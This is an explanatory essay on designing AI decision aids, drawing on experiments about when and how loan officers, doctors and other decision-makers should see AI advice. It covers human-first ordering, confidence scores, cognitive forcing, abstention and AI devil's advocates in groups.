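The software itself should keep the person's and the AI's judgments separate. Six of the 43 human-first doctors didn't follow the trial's instructions in every case, for instance by failing to start a new conversation, which could let one case influence the next. The person's view can also reach the model by other routes, such as a referral letter that names the suspected disease. The bank's model is safe from this as long as it works only from accounts and credit history, but a language model that also read the officer's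 notes would not be. The two judgments also have to be independent if an organisation wants to combine them by a rule.

### Advice on request and advice after a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested showing the AI's answer only when people asked for it. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it on only 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way.

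Participants followed the AI more when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked when they couldn't decide, and so couldn't judge the answer they got. On pairs that the AI got wrong, people who hadn't asked did better than people who saw its answer. Participants presumably didn't ask about the pairs they found easy, so some of this difference comes from those pairs being easier rather than from making the AI's answer optional.

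In another experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces in a pair were. Those who asked then followed the AI less, probably because they already doubted it. The score did not improve their accuracy, and when the AI was right, they were less accurate on the pairs where they had asked for it. A bank that logs clicks on a "show details" button should therefore not assume that officers who click trust the AI more.

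To ask the AI only when necessary, people must be able to do much of the task themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

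In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. Later experiments gave some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, which should have made "I don't know" more attractive. In the version that reminded them of these payments at every question, 41% of answers without AI were "I don't know", compared with 8% when people could request advice. When the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 39% and 7%. Having to request advice did little to prevent this drop because people requested it for most questions, averaging between 4.5 and 5.4 of the six, depending on the experiment and the payment.

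Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI got 9% of the questions right, while those without it got 28%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. These experiments had no human-first condition, so they don't show whether recording an answer first would have preserved people's doubts. It would at least have recorded those doubts if the form allowed "unsure" as an answer. Without that option, a loan officer who must enter "approve" or "decline" before seeing the model's output can end up committed to a guess.

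Kokje and colleagues' last experiment combined human-first judgment with selective advice. All 86 participants judged some pairs alone, some with the AI's answer visible, and some by answering first and then seeing the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table gives the number of wrong answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| | AI right (3,182 decisions) | AI wrong (258 decisions) |
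|---|---|---|
| Provisional answers, before any AI output | 338 | 66 |
| Final answers, AI shown only after a disagreement | 138 | 97 |
| Final answers, AI shown at once | 192 | 73 |

Final accuracy was 93.2% when the AI appeared only after a disagreement and 92.3% when it appeared at once, a difference that could be due to chance. People who answered first made better use of correct output but suffered more from wrong output, the opposite of what we would expect if committing to an answer made people resist advice. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance at the cost of more under-reliance. In 66 cases, they note, the participant and the AI had made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. With those cases excluded, participants who answered first resisted wrong advice better. But the pairs that both the participant and the AI got wrong were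 presumably just as hard when the AI's answer appeared at once, and the comparison excludes them only from the answer-first condition. With all cases included, answering first did not protect people from the AI's errors.

This may be because people pay more attention to a message that appears only when something may be wrong than to one that appears every time. If so, the result has more to do with selective warnings than with who judges first. The AI also gave only three wrong answers per person in each condition, so the right-hand column is much less certain than the left.

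### Is following the AI a bias?

Researchers often describe people who follow wrong AI output as showing anchoring bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that much of this behaviour is sensible. His main example is a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that a model predicting students' results was 85% accurate and showed them practice cases that matched that figure. On the real task, the model was about 60% accurate. When it was wrong, participants did worse than people working without it, and the researchers took this as evidence that anchoring had harmed their performance. Collins replies that participants could have avoided the loss only by ignoring the model, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told.

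The loan officer's numbers support him. She is right on 80% of files and the model on 90%, with independent errors, so the odds that the model is right when they disagree are

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25 to 1.

If she knows nothing else about a file, she should follow the model, although this will lead her to make 80 errors per 1,000 files even if she isn't biased. But if she is right 95% of the time about seasonal businesses and the model is still right 90% of the time, the odds that the model is right when they disagree on those files fall to about 0.5 to 1, so she should trust herself.

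The same reasoning applies to numerical estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, reports that participants moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate, and compares this with research suggesting that people should move about 50%. But halfway is best only if the person and the AI are equally accurate. For two independent and unbiased estimates, the best weight to put on the AI's is

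person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + AI's error variance).

If the AI's typical error is half the person's, that comes to 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. The study also found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's estimate. Even this could be sensible, because people estimate less accurately when they hurry.

Marcoccia and colleagues' participants acted reasonably on a mistaken belief about the AI. The researchers argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. Its errors made the advice harmful, but participants had little reason to expect them. When the researchers put the same questions to three better-known models, they often got all but the hardest one right. With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays whenever someone is more than 50% sure, and participants who had both AI and payment reported an average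 confidence of 74 out of 100.

Sensible updating doesn't explain everything, however. Wu and colleagues asked 289 people for numerical estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi, and gave them a clearly implausible number either before or after some background information. Estimates shifted more towards the number when it came first. This effect is a bias, since the number told participants nothing useful.

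Fogliato and colleagues' data also show a sign of bias. All the radiologists could see the AI's confidence score, and a red flag marked scores of 60% or more, so the flag added almost no information. Yet AI-first radiologists reported 48% of the findings scoring just above the threshold and only 20% of those just below it, compared with 40% and 25% in the human-first group. A person weighing the scores properly would not treat 59% and 60% so differently. Treating them differently may still be a reasonable shortcut for someone checking 33 findings per image, and the bank could reduce the effect by removing the flag and keeping the score.

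Comparing the two orders also tests how well people weigh evidence, because someone who weighs it correctly reaches the same conclusion whichever piece she sees first. Both groups of radiologists had the image and the AI's output before giving their final answers, but they agreed with its flags at different rates. Unless that difference was due to chance, at least one group was weighing the evidence badly. The human-first group may have been giving the AI too little weight, since it outperformed the radiologists on most measures. Collins thinks this is the more common problem, and his view is supported by the usual finding that people working with an AI better than they are do worse than the AI alone.

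People can also follow an AI too readily. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with 359 people, those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

If people follow an AI because they overrate it, correcting their beliefs might work better than changing who judges first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a series of experiments with laypeople on a simulated medical task, found that a warning reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias, and found no evidence that the type of error made a difference. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) sets out the design of a laboratory experiment that would compare the two remedies directly, but has no results yet. Participants would make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation, with the AI's advice before or after their own forecast, and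 with or without a warning about its accuracy. The comparison would be useful because a warning takes much less effort than asking for a provisional judgment on every case.

### When to use each order

The choice depends on how often the AI is right and on how much people gain or lose from seeing its output first. AI-first is better on average if

share of cases where the AI is right × gain when it is right > share where it is wrong × loss when it is wrong.

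In Fogliato and colleagues' clearest findings, having the AI judge first gained 2 points when the AI was right and lost 4 when it was wrong. With those figures, the gains outweigh the losses if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the errors people make when the AI is wrong are five times as serious as those they make when it is right, the AI has to be right about 91% of the time. The figures come from a small experiment, and both effects were reversed in Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, so an organisation needs to measure its own gain and loss before relying on this calculation.

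Having the AI judge first suits work where the AI is clearly more accurate than the people using it and they can quickly check its output against the evidence. The more accurate the AI, the more an organisation loses when people reject its output. This order also suits work where the AI mainly suggests possibilities, as in diagnosis, where a doctor can't consider a disease she hasn't thought of. Everett and colleagues' result for final diagnoses and next steps gives some support to this.

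It is better for the person to judge first when people are at least as accurate as the AI or know things it doesn't, as a loan officer who has visited the bakery might. They will have good reasons for many of their disagreements with the AI, and seeing its answer first could stop them from working those reasons out. This order also suits organisations that need to know what their staff would have decided alone. It works poorly if people will enter any provisional judgment just to see the AI's output.

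Kokje and colleagues suggest delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control and healthcare, and immediate advice where saving time matters more. But the level of risk isn't enough to decide the timing. They also note that face-matching systems can be so much more accurate than people that rejecting correct output becomes the bigger concern. A border officer who overrules a correct "mismatch" lets through someone using another person's passport, which is as serious as accepting a wrong "match".

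Advice on request suits experienced people who can handle most cases alone and would find constant output distracting. The bank should first check how often its officers ask and whether they ask about the right files. If they ask about nearly every file, the button only adds a click. If they rarely ask, the model can't correct the mistakes they are confident about.

A milder version of human-first lets people read the case before they see the AI's output, without making them commit to an answer. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would weaken anchoring, and so does *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Its 278 participants read AI summaries and customer reviews of products on Amazon. The summaries changed opinions more when people saw them before the reviews than after, while the reviews had similar influence in either position. Opinions about products such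 as a dog leash have no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the delay improves decisions. A bank could still try it without giving its officers extra work.

The bank can also mix the two orders, showing officers the model's output immediately on most files and asking for their provisional judgment first on a random one in ten. It would keep most of the benefit of a more accurate model and still learn how well its officers judge without it.

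## Choosing what an AI advisor says

Once the bank has decided when its officers see the model's output, it has to decide what that output contains. The model's assessment of the baker could reach the officer in any of these forms:

| Form | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Decline" |
| Recommendation with reasons or confidence | "Decline (71% confident): sales fell three months running" |
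| Evidence without a recommendation | Facts that point towards repayment and facts that point towards default |
| Questions | "If sales fell last winter, does it follow that the baker will default?" |
| Silence on some cases | "No advice available" |

An officer can follow a plain recommendation without understanding the file. The other forms take more effort from her, and designers use them hoping that people will catch more of the AI's mistakes.

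*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiments, gives two reasons for looking beyond recommendations. People over-relied more on an AI that made recommendations the longer they used it, even when their sessions were short and spread over a longer period. On hard decisions, a recommendation did little to improve their understanding, so they had little choice but to follow it. Pilots told the group that they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but also rejected the idea of checking every recommendation.

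### Recommender, analyzer and devil's advocate

In their news-sorting experiment, Ma and colleagues had all participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. They compared a *recommender*, an *analyzer* that gave evidence on every category and marked the two the model ranked most likely, and a *devil's advocate* that argued against the participant's answer and suggested another category to consider.

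People in a pilot test sorted about 80% of the 20 items correctly. In the experiment, some participants worked with an AI that was right on 90% of the items and the others with one that was right on 65%. The researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

| | AI right on 90% | AI right on 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommender beat both others | Analyzer scored highest, but its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate |
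| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyzer | Lower with the analyzer and the devil's advocate than with the recommender |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

The reversal makes sense given how accurate the participants were compared with each AI. Suppose their errors were independent of the AI's. When only one of the two was right, the odds were 2.25 to 1 that it was the strong AI, the same as for the loan officer and her model. With the weak AI, the odds were about 2 to 1 that it was the participant. A recommendation was therefore usually worth taking only if it came from the strong AI, although the words the weak AI highlighted could still be useful.

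The weak AI also seemed to help as an analyzer or devil's advocate when both it and the participant had started out wrong. This is plausible because a recommendation that matches someone's mistake confirms it, while evidence about other categories might lead them to reconsider. Ma and colleagues did not test these subsets statistically because they contained too few answers.

Each combination of role and accuracy in the experiment had little more than 20 participants, and the strong AI made only two errors, so its over-reliance scores are based on two news items. The over-reliance measure also includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. This is a particular problem for the analyzer and devil's advocate roles because neither displayed the AI's answer.

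Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy, and with the weak AI they preferred the analyzer. A group that can argue back might find a devil's advocate more useful.

### Letting the person propose the answer

The analyzer is based on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller that a decision aid should evaluate people's hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. Researchers call this evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven decision support. As quoted in *A Beautiful Mind* (2025), Miller wanted AI to provide "evidence to support or refute human judgements" and to explain the trade-offs between options.

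For example, the officer might suspect that the baker's falling sales are seasonal. When she asks, the software shows her which facts in the accounts fit a seasonal dip and which don't. She can then ask the same about a lasting decline. She decides which explanations to examine and draws the conclusion herself.

An AI advisor can help people evaluate their own hypotheses instead of recommending a decision. The argument for this is that an explained recommendation gives people the wrong task. A loan officer considering a bakery's application has to check the model's reasoning when she should be assessing the borrower, and her knowledge of bakeries may be of little use for checking a model. When she evaluates her own hypothesis, she can use that knowledge, and she has no answer to copy. However, she may never ask about a possibility she has overlooked, and if the model is better than she is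 at assessing borrowers, she misses its recommendation, the most useful thing the software could provide.

The experiments so far have tested a simpler version that displays evidence on every option at once. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, ran a larger test than Ma and colleagues. Participants used eight facts about a house to judge whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price. Both the 97 who saw a recommendation and the 97 who saw only evidence were more accurate than people working alone.

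When their first answer differed from the model's, participants switched to the model's answer 41% of the time with the recommender and 39% of the time with the analyzer. The analyzer never displayed that answer, but participants may have inferred it by seeing which price had the most evidence in its favour. Ma and colleagues did find less switching with their analyzer, so the layout or the task may matter. Still, a bank that removes the word "decline" from the screen shouldn't assume that it has hidden the recommendation.

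### Reasons that people can check

A more common approach is to keep the recommendation and add an explanation. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

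This condition is a good test for any explanation the bank considers. If the model's reason is "two missed payments in March", the officer can check the March statement. If it is a list of forty weighted factors, checking it would take longer than assessing the loan, and she will probably accept or ignore the whole list. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more, so giving less information is not a reliable way to make people think.

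The fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* put the source documents next to the AI's verdict. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims, and the AI was right about half of them. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked on only 10–28% of the links. Participants in this experiment used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

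Written explanations made no detectable difference to those rates, whether they gave reasons for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty. But fewer participants opened every document when they were given an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups) than when they weren't (83%). Some participants seem to have relied on the explanation instead of reading all the evidence.

The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Participants who didn't use the verdict could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. A loan officer with a queue of files would have to spend time on that research, so she might follow the model more often.

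### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help the officer decide which recommendations to check. It is well calibrated if, for example, the model is right on 80% of the files where it reports 80% confidence. Suppose the officer's 80% accuracy doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If the model disagrees with her at 60% confidence, the odds that it is right are

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.375 to 1,

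so she should keep her answer. At 95% confidence the odds are 4.75 to 1, and she should switch. Without the score, she would have to treat both disagreements alike.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI's stated confidence. In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw the answers of a simulated AI that was right on half of them, and could then revise their own. Each AI answer was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the label fitted (high when the AI was right or low when it was wrong), and by 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading.

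Participants followed the label whether or not it was accurate. They were more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when these were labelled "high", and they usually kept their own wrong answer when the AI's right one was labelled "low". A badly calibrated label can therefore increase both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The 20-point gain is too optimistic a forecast for a real system. The fitting labels in this experiment effectively told participants whether the AI was right, whereas even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The two sets of puzzles also differed, so some of the gain may come from a difference in difficulty.

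Other results on showing the AI's certainty are mixed. People in *Show me the evidence* used the AI's verdict more often when its stated certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%), but Raees and Papangelis include displays of uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Before displaying a confidence score, the bank should group old files into bands by the model's confidence and count how often the model was right in each band.

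### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggested that adding reasons often fails because people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead develop a general rule about when to follow the AI, such as "it's usually right about small loans".

Their remedy was cognitive forcing, or designing the interface to interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's advice. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, pause for a "diagnostic time-out", or name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. With AI, the interface might delay the recommendation, show only part of it, or require the user to make a provisional judgment first.

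*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that people found the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most. These people probably needed the forcing least. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition.

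Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how such interventions affect reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice. They recruited 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for this advice to be right on half of the logic questions.

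One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer that they should verify it. A third saw red highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth saw an argument for the answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work it out.

The first two columns below show how participants responded when the advice on a logic question differed from their first answer. The last column applies those rates to the bank's 260 disagreements, in which the model is right 180 times and the officer 80 times.

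| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right answers in the bank's 260 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 154 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 173 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 143 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 155 |

Leaving the answer implicit would prevent about 15 errors at the bank and cause about 14. Highlighting would cause more errors than it prevented. Both led participants to reject wrong advice significantly more often. Participants also used right advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance. However, the estimation task had a similar pattern, and there the drop was clearly significant. The share of participants who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67% when they had to do the final calculation themselves.

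On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice. It is also the easiest of the three to implement. But it had no such effect on the estimates, the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and each participant saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears every time, and an officer who has seen it on hundreds of files probably no longer notices it.

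### Adapting the support to the person

Later designs intervene only when someone seems likely to benefit. Harvard's engineering school describes two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, in which participants chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. The researchers first measured participants' skill at the task and their need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Software then chose the type of support for each decision using reinforcement learning, a method that learns which choices give the best results. One version aimed for accurate decisions and another for participants' longer-term learning. Participants using the accuracy version made better decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation.

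*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simpler approach, based on users' trust in the AI as measured on a ten-point scale. When trust was above 8, the interface made users wait ten seconds between seeing the recommendation and deciding, which can give a trusting person time to notice a mistake. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was below 5, the interface showed an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds before the recommendation. This had no such benefit, as the delay gave distrustful users no new reason to believe the answer.

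Adaptive support avoids slowing down every decision, but the bank would need to know something about each officer. The questionnaire results in *Show me the evidence* suggested that trust scores may be a poor guide to that.

### Questioning the person's reasoning

An advisor can also respond to the person's reasons. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), participants making investment decisions used one AI that gave recommendations and another that commented on their written rationale. The commenting AI fitted better into their own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending AI gave them more new ideas with less effort.

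Phrasing an AI advisor's comments as questions may help people notice bad logic. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at spotting flawed claims when explanations took the form "If this is so, does that follow?" than when the same explanations were written as statements.

Tian and colleagues built a more systematic critic, which they call AI-assisted critical thinking. Applied to the baker's loan, it would work like this:

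1. The officer predicts repayment, picks the facts she is relying on (steady sales and low debt), and states her confidence.
2. The software calculates the model's confidence in repayment from those two facts alone, say 80%. It then adds or removes one fact at a time. Adding an expiring supply contract might lower the figure to 62%.
3. It asks her how much the contract would change her own confidence.
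4. Only then does it show her the 18-point drop, along with the repayment record of past borrowers with the same features.
5. She keeps or changes her answer. She never sees the model's own prediction.

In the house-price experiment, 104 people used this critic. They followed the model's wrong predictions 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw recommendations. They also failed to follow its right predictions more often, 28% compared with 20%. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other group, including people with no AI. They reported more mental effort, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer about their preference would rather have had a plain recommendation.

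The critic therefore prevented about 13 errors for every 100 wrong predictions and caused about 8 for every 100 right ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the critic would improve accuracy only where the model was right less than about 62% of the time. That figure is an upper estimate, because someone who rejected a wrong "medium" could still wrongly choose "high". The model in the experiment was right more often than that, on 80% of the houses. If following a wrong prediction did five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the critic would be worth using where the model was right up to about 89% of the time.

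Over-reliance fell only among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar with AI, or had a degree. Tian and colleagues examined many subgroups, so these patterns need a separate test. It is plausible, though, that people need some knowledge of a subject to use criticism about it.

### Saying nothing on some cases

Designers can also have an AI abstain when its advice is likely to be poor. The remaining advice is then more accurate, but that alone doesn't improve the decisions. Suppose the bank's model abstains on the 200 files where it is least certain, though it would have been right on 140 of them. The advice it still gives, on the other 800, is 95% accurate. If the officer gets only 130 of the 200 right alone, she would have done better by following the model. Abstaining helps if she gets 160 right alone and seeing the model's output would have led her to get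 some of those wrong.

An AI's silence on some cases may also affect how people treat its advice on the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. About half the participants were told that the AI advised only when its input would be useful, and then saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. The others got advice every time. In the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation that differed from their own answer.

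Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, the acceptance rate for those recommendations was 38% when the AI always gave advice and 53% when it sometimes abstained. Among the rest, the rates were 73% and 68%, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, since their actual accuracy on the task did not predict who responded well to abstention.

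Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase in acceptance to reduced mental burden, since self-rated experts found it less tiring to use an AI that sometimes stayed silent. But in their own analysis, reduced burden explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the increase remains unexplained. Perhaps silence makes an advisor seem more discerning, although these participants reported no greater confidence in its recommendations.

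The AI in this experiment never gave bad advice, so the experiment did not test over-reliance. If experts become more receptive to an AI that abstains, they may also accept more of its remaining mistakes. A bank whose experienced officers have begun to ignore the model might still try having it abstain, especially if it does so on the files where the officers do better alone.

### Matching the output to the AI's accuracy

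Most ways of withholding or obscuring an answer make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong. This is what we would expect if people can't tell which advice is wrong, because they would follow less of all of it when following becomes harder. To reduce acceptance of wrong advice without losing as much right advice, the output has to include information that helps people tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, such as a well-calibrated confidence score or a document they can check quickly.

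The bank can use its own disagreements to decide whether to withhold a recommendation. Doing so improves accuracy if

share of disagreements where the AI is wrong × increase in wrong advice rejected > share where the AI is right × increase in right advice rejected.

If an AI advisor is clearly more accurate than the people using it, it should state its recommendation, because making its advice harder to follow will usually cause more errors than it prevents. Adding evidence is worthwhile if people can check it quickly, and adding confidence scores is worthwhile if the scores have been tested.

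If the AI and the person are about equally accurate, a recommendation alone gives the person no good way to settle a disagreement. Confidence and checkable evidence matter most in this situation because they can show which of the two is more likely to be right about the specific case.

If the AI is less accurate than the person but detects things the person might miss, it should present evidence on each option without recommending one. Ma and colleagues' results with the weak AI support this, but not conclusively. If the AI's evidence is also poor, it should say nothing.

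These comparisons should use accuracy on the type of case being decided, since one model can be better than an officer on salaried borrowers and worse on seasonal businesses. Ma and colleagues suggest switching the AI's role according to its confidence, so that it makes a recommendation only when it is confident and otherwise just provides analysis. At the bank, the AI could recommend "decline" on a salaried borrower's file but only list points for and against on the baker's.

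## Using AI as a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not it has reason to think the position is wrong. The individuals who sorted news items with a devil's advocate were reluctant to keep using it, but the technique is mainly meant for groups, whose members often hide their doubts to avoid a quarrel. Suppose three officers decide the bank's larger loans together. The model recommends lending £2 million to a hotel, and all three agree within a minute. A second AI system could then give them reasons to refuse. It would do this whether the loan was sound or bad, to encourage the officers to look at the file again.

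### Sincere and role-played dissent

Managers and researchers were already debating the value of devil's advocates when Schwenk (1984), in *Devil's Advocacy in Managerial Decision-Making*, reviewed the evidence and suggested how to use them. Researchers often compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans that rest on opposite assumptions, and with the consensus approach, in which members talk until they find an answer they can all accept. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared all three among fast-advancing middle managers.

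*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that earlier research had also found both techniques worked better than giving a group expert advice without criticism. The comparison with expert advice is the closest to a group that has an AI recommendation.

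The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that pretending to disagree works as well as disagreeing. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments on this question. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favoured a low payment. In some versions, a third person argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

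In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. In their own experiment, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. These experiments measured people's thinking and ideas, so they don't show which kind of dissenter persuades more people. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

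Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* that people who act as devil's advocate may worry about their standing in the group, while software has no standing to lose. This advantage probably doesn't solve Nemeth's problem, because officers who know that the software objects to everything also know that it is playing a part.

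### Why a constant objection carries no information

A warning is informative if it appears more often when something is wrong. For an objector that targets the model's advice, the effect on the odds is

odds that the model is wrong after an objection = odds before × (chance of an objection when the model is wrong ÷ chance of an objection when it is right).

A devil's advocate objects every time, so an objection is equally likely whether the advice is right or wrong, and it doesn't change the odds that the advice is wrong. If the model gives correct advice on 900 files in 1,000, officers will see 900 objections to correct advice and 100 to wrong advice. An officer who gives way to objections just because they were raised will do worse than one who ignores them.

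The content of an objection can still help. For example, the officers might learn from it that the hotel's main contract expires in March. Objections to a bad loan might also be more convincing than objections to a good one, although the difference is harder to see when a language model writes fluently on either side. Any benefit therefore has to come from the thinking that the objection prompts. A reviewer that speaks only when it finds an error is different, because the officers can learn something from whether it objects.

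### Groups predicting reoffending

Chiang and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates in groups that already had an AI advisor. Their earlier research had found that groups over-rely on AI more than individuals do. The new experiment had 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three. Participants read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years.

The researchers deliberately gave the advisor a blind spot by training it on American court records that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. It was 66% accurate overall on test cases but only 48% accurate on the kind of defendant it hadn't been trained on. Participants first practised with it on eight cases, none of them from the blind spot, and saw it get six right.

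Each group then judged eight defendants. For each defendant, members made their own predictions, saw the advisor's, discussed the case by text and made final predictions. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision. A quarter of the defendants came from the blind spot. On the cases the researchers had selected, the advisor was right about 4.5 times out of eight on average.

Some groups had no objector. The others had one of four, all running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. They differed in two ways:

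| | Objects to the advisor's prediction | Objects to the group's first majority |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks only at the start | Three short criticisms of the prediction | Three short criticisms of the majority view |
| Replies during discussion | Challenges members who argue for the prediction | Challenges members who argue for the majority view |

The software behind the interactive objectors checked whether each message analysed the case, then whether it supported the view being challenged. It objected only to messages that did both, writing a sentence or two that questioned the member's reasoning.

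Of the four objectors, only the interactive one that argued against the advisor's prediction significantly improved accuracy compared with having no objector. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With four objectors to compare, one such result could easily be luck. If the comparisons were independent and none of the objectors worked, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be nearly one in five.

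None of the four objectors significantly reduced acceptance of the advisor's wrong predictions. The one that spoke only at the start and criticized the prediction may have led groups to accept more of the right ones, although this could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it resembles Nemeth's finding, since a group that has answered three weak criticisms may feel surer of its original view.

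The successful objector also helped mainly on familiar cases, not on the blind spot where the groups most needed help. Chiang and colleagues point out that it was given the advisor's predictions but no information about the advisor's training. One objector rightly asked a group whether the advisor was biased against Black defendants, but the group had no way to find out.

The experiment favoured objections because the advisor was wrong in over 40% of the cases, so an objection to its prediction was right almost half the time. An objection to the bank's model would be right on one file in ten.

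### Objecting to the AI or to the group

Objections to the group's majority made no significant difference to accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that they may not have been persuasive enough, or may have dented members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. There may be a simpler explanation. When only two answers are possible, the two targets differ only if the group and the advisor disagree:

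| Group's first majority | AI advisor | Objector to the advisor argues for | Objector to the majority argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Decline | Decline |
| Approve | Decline | Approve | Decline |

In the second row, the objector to the majority argues for the advisor's answer, so the group hears the same view from two AI systems. This is useful if the advisor is usually right in such disagreements and harmful if it isn't. Whether the devil's advocate should challenge the majority or the AI's advice therefore depends on how accurate the people and the advisor are. The experiment is also weak evidence that challenging the AI's advice is better in general, because the direct comparison between the two targets was not quite significant (p = 0.064).

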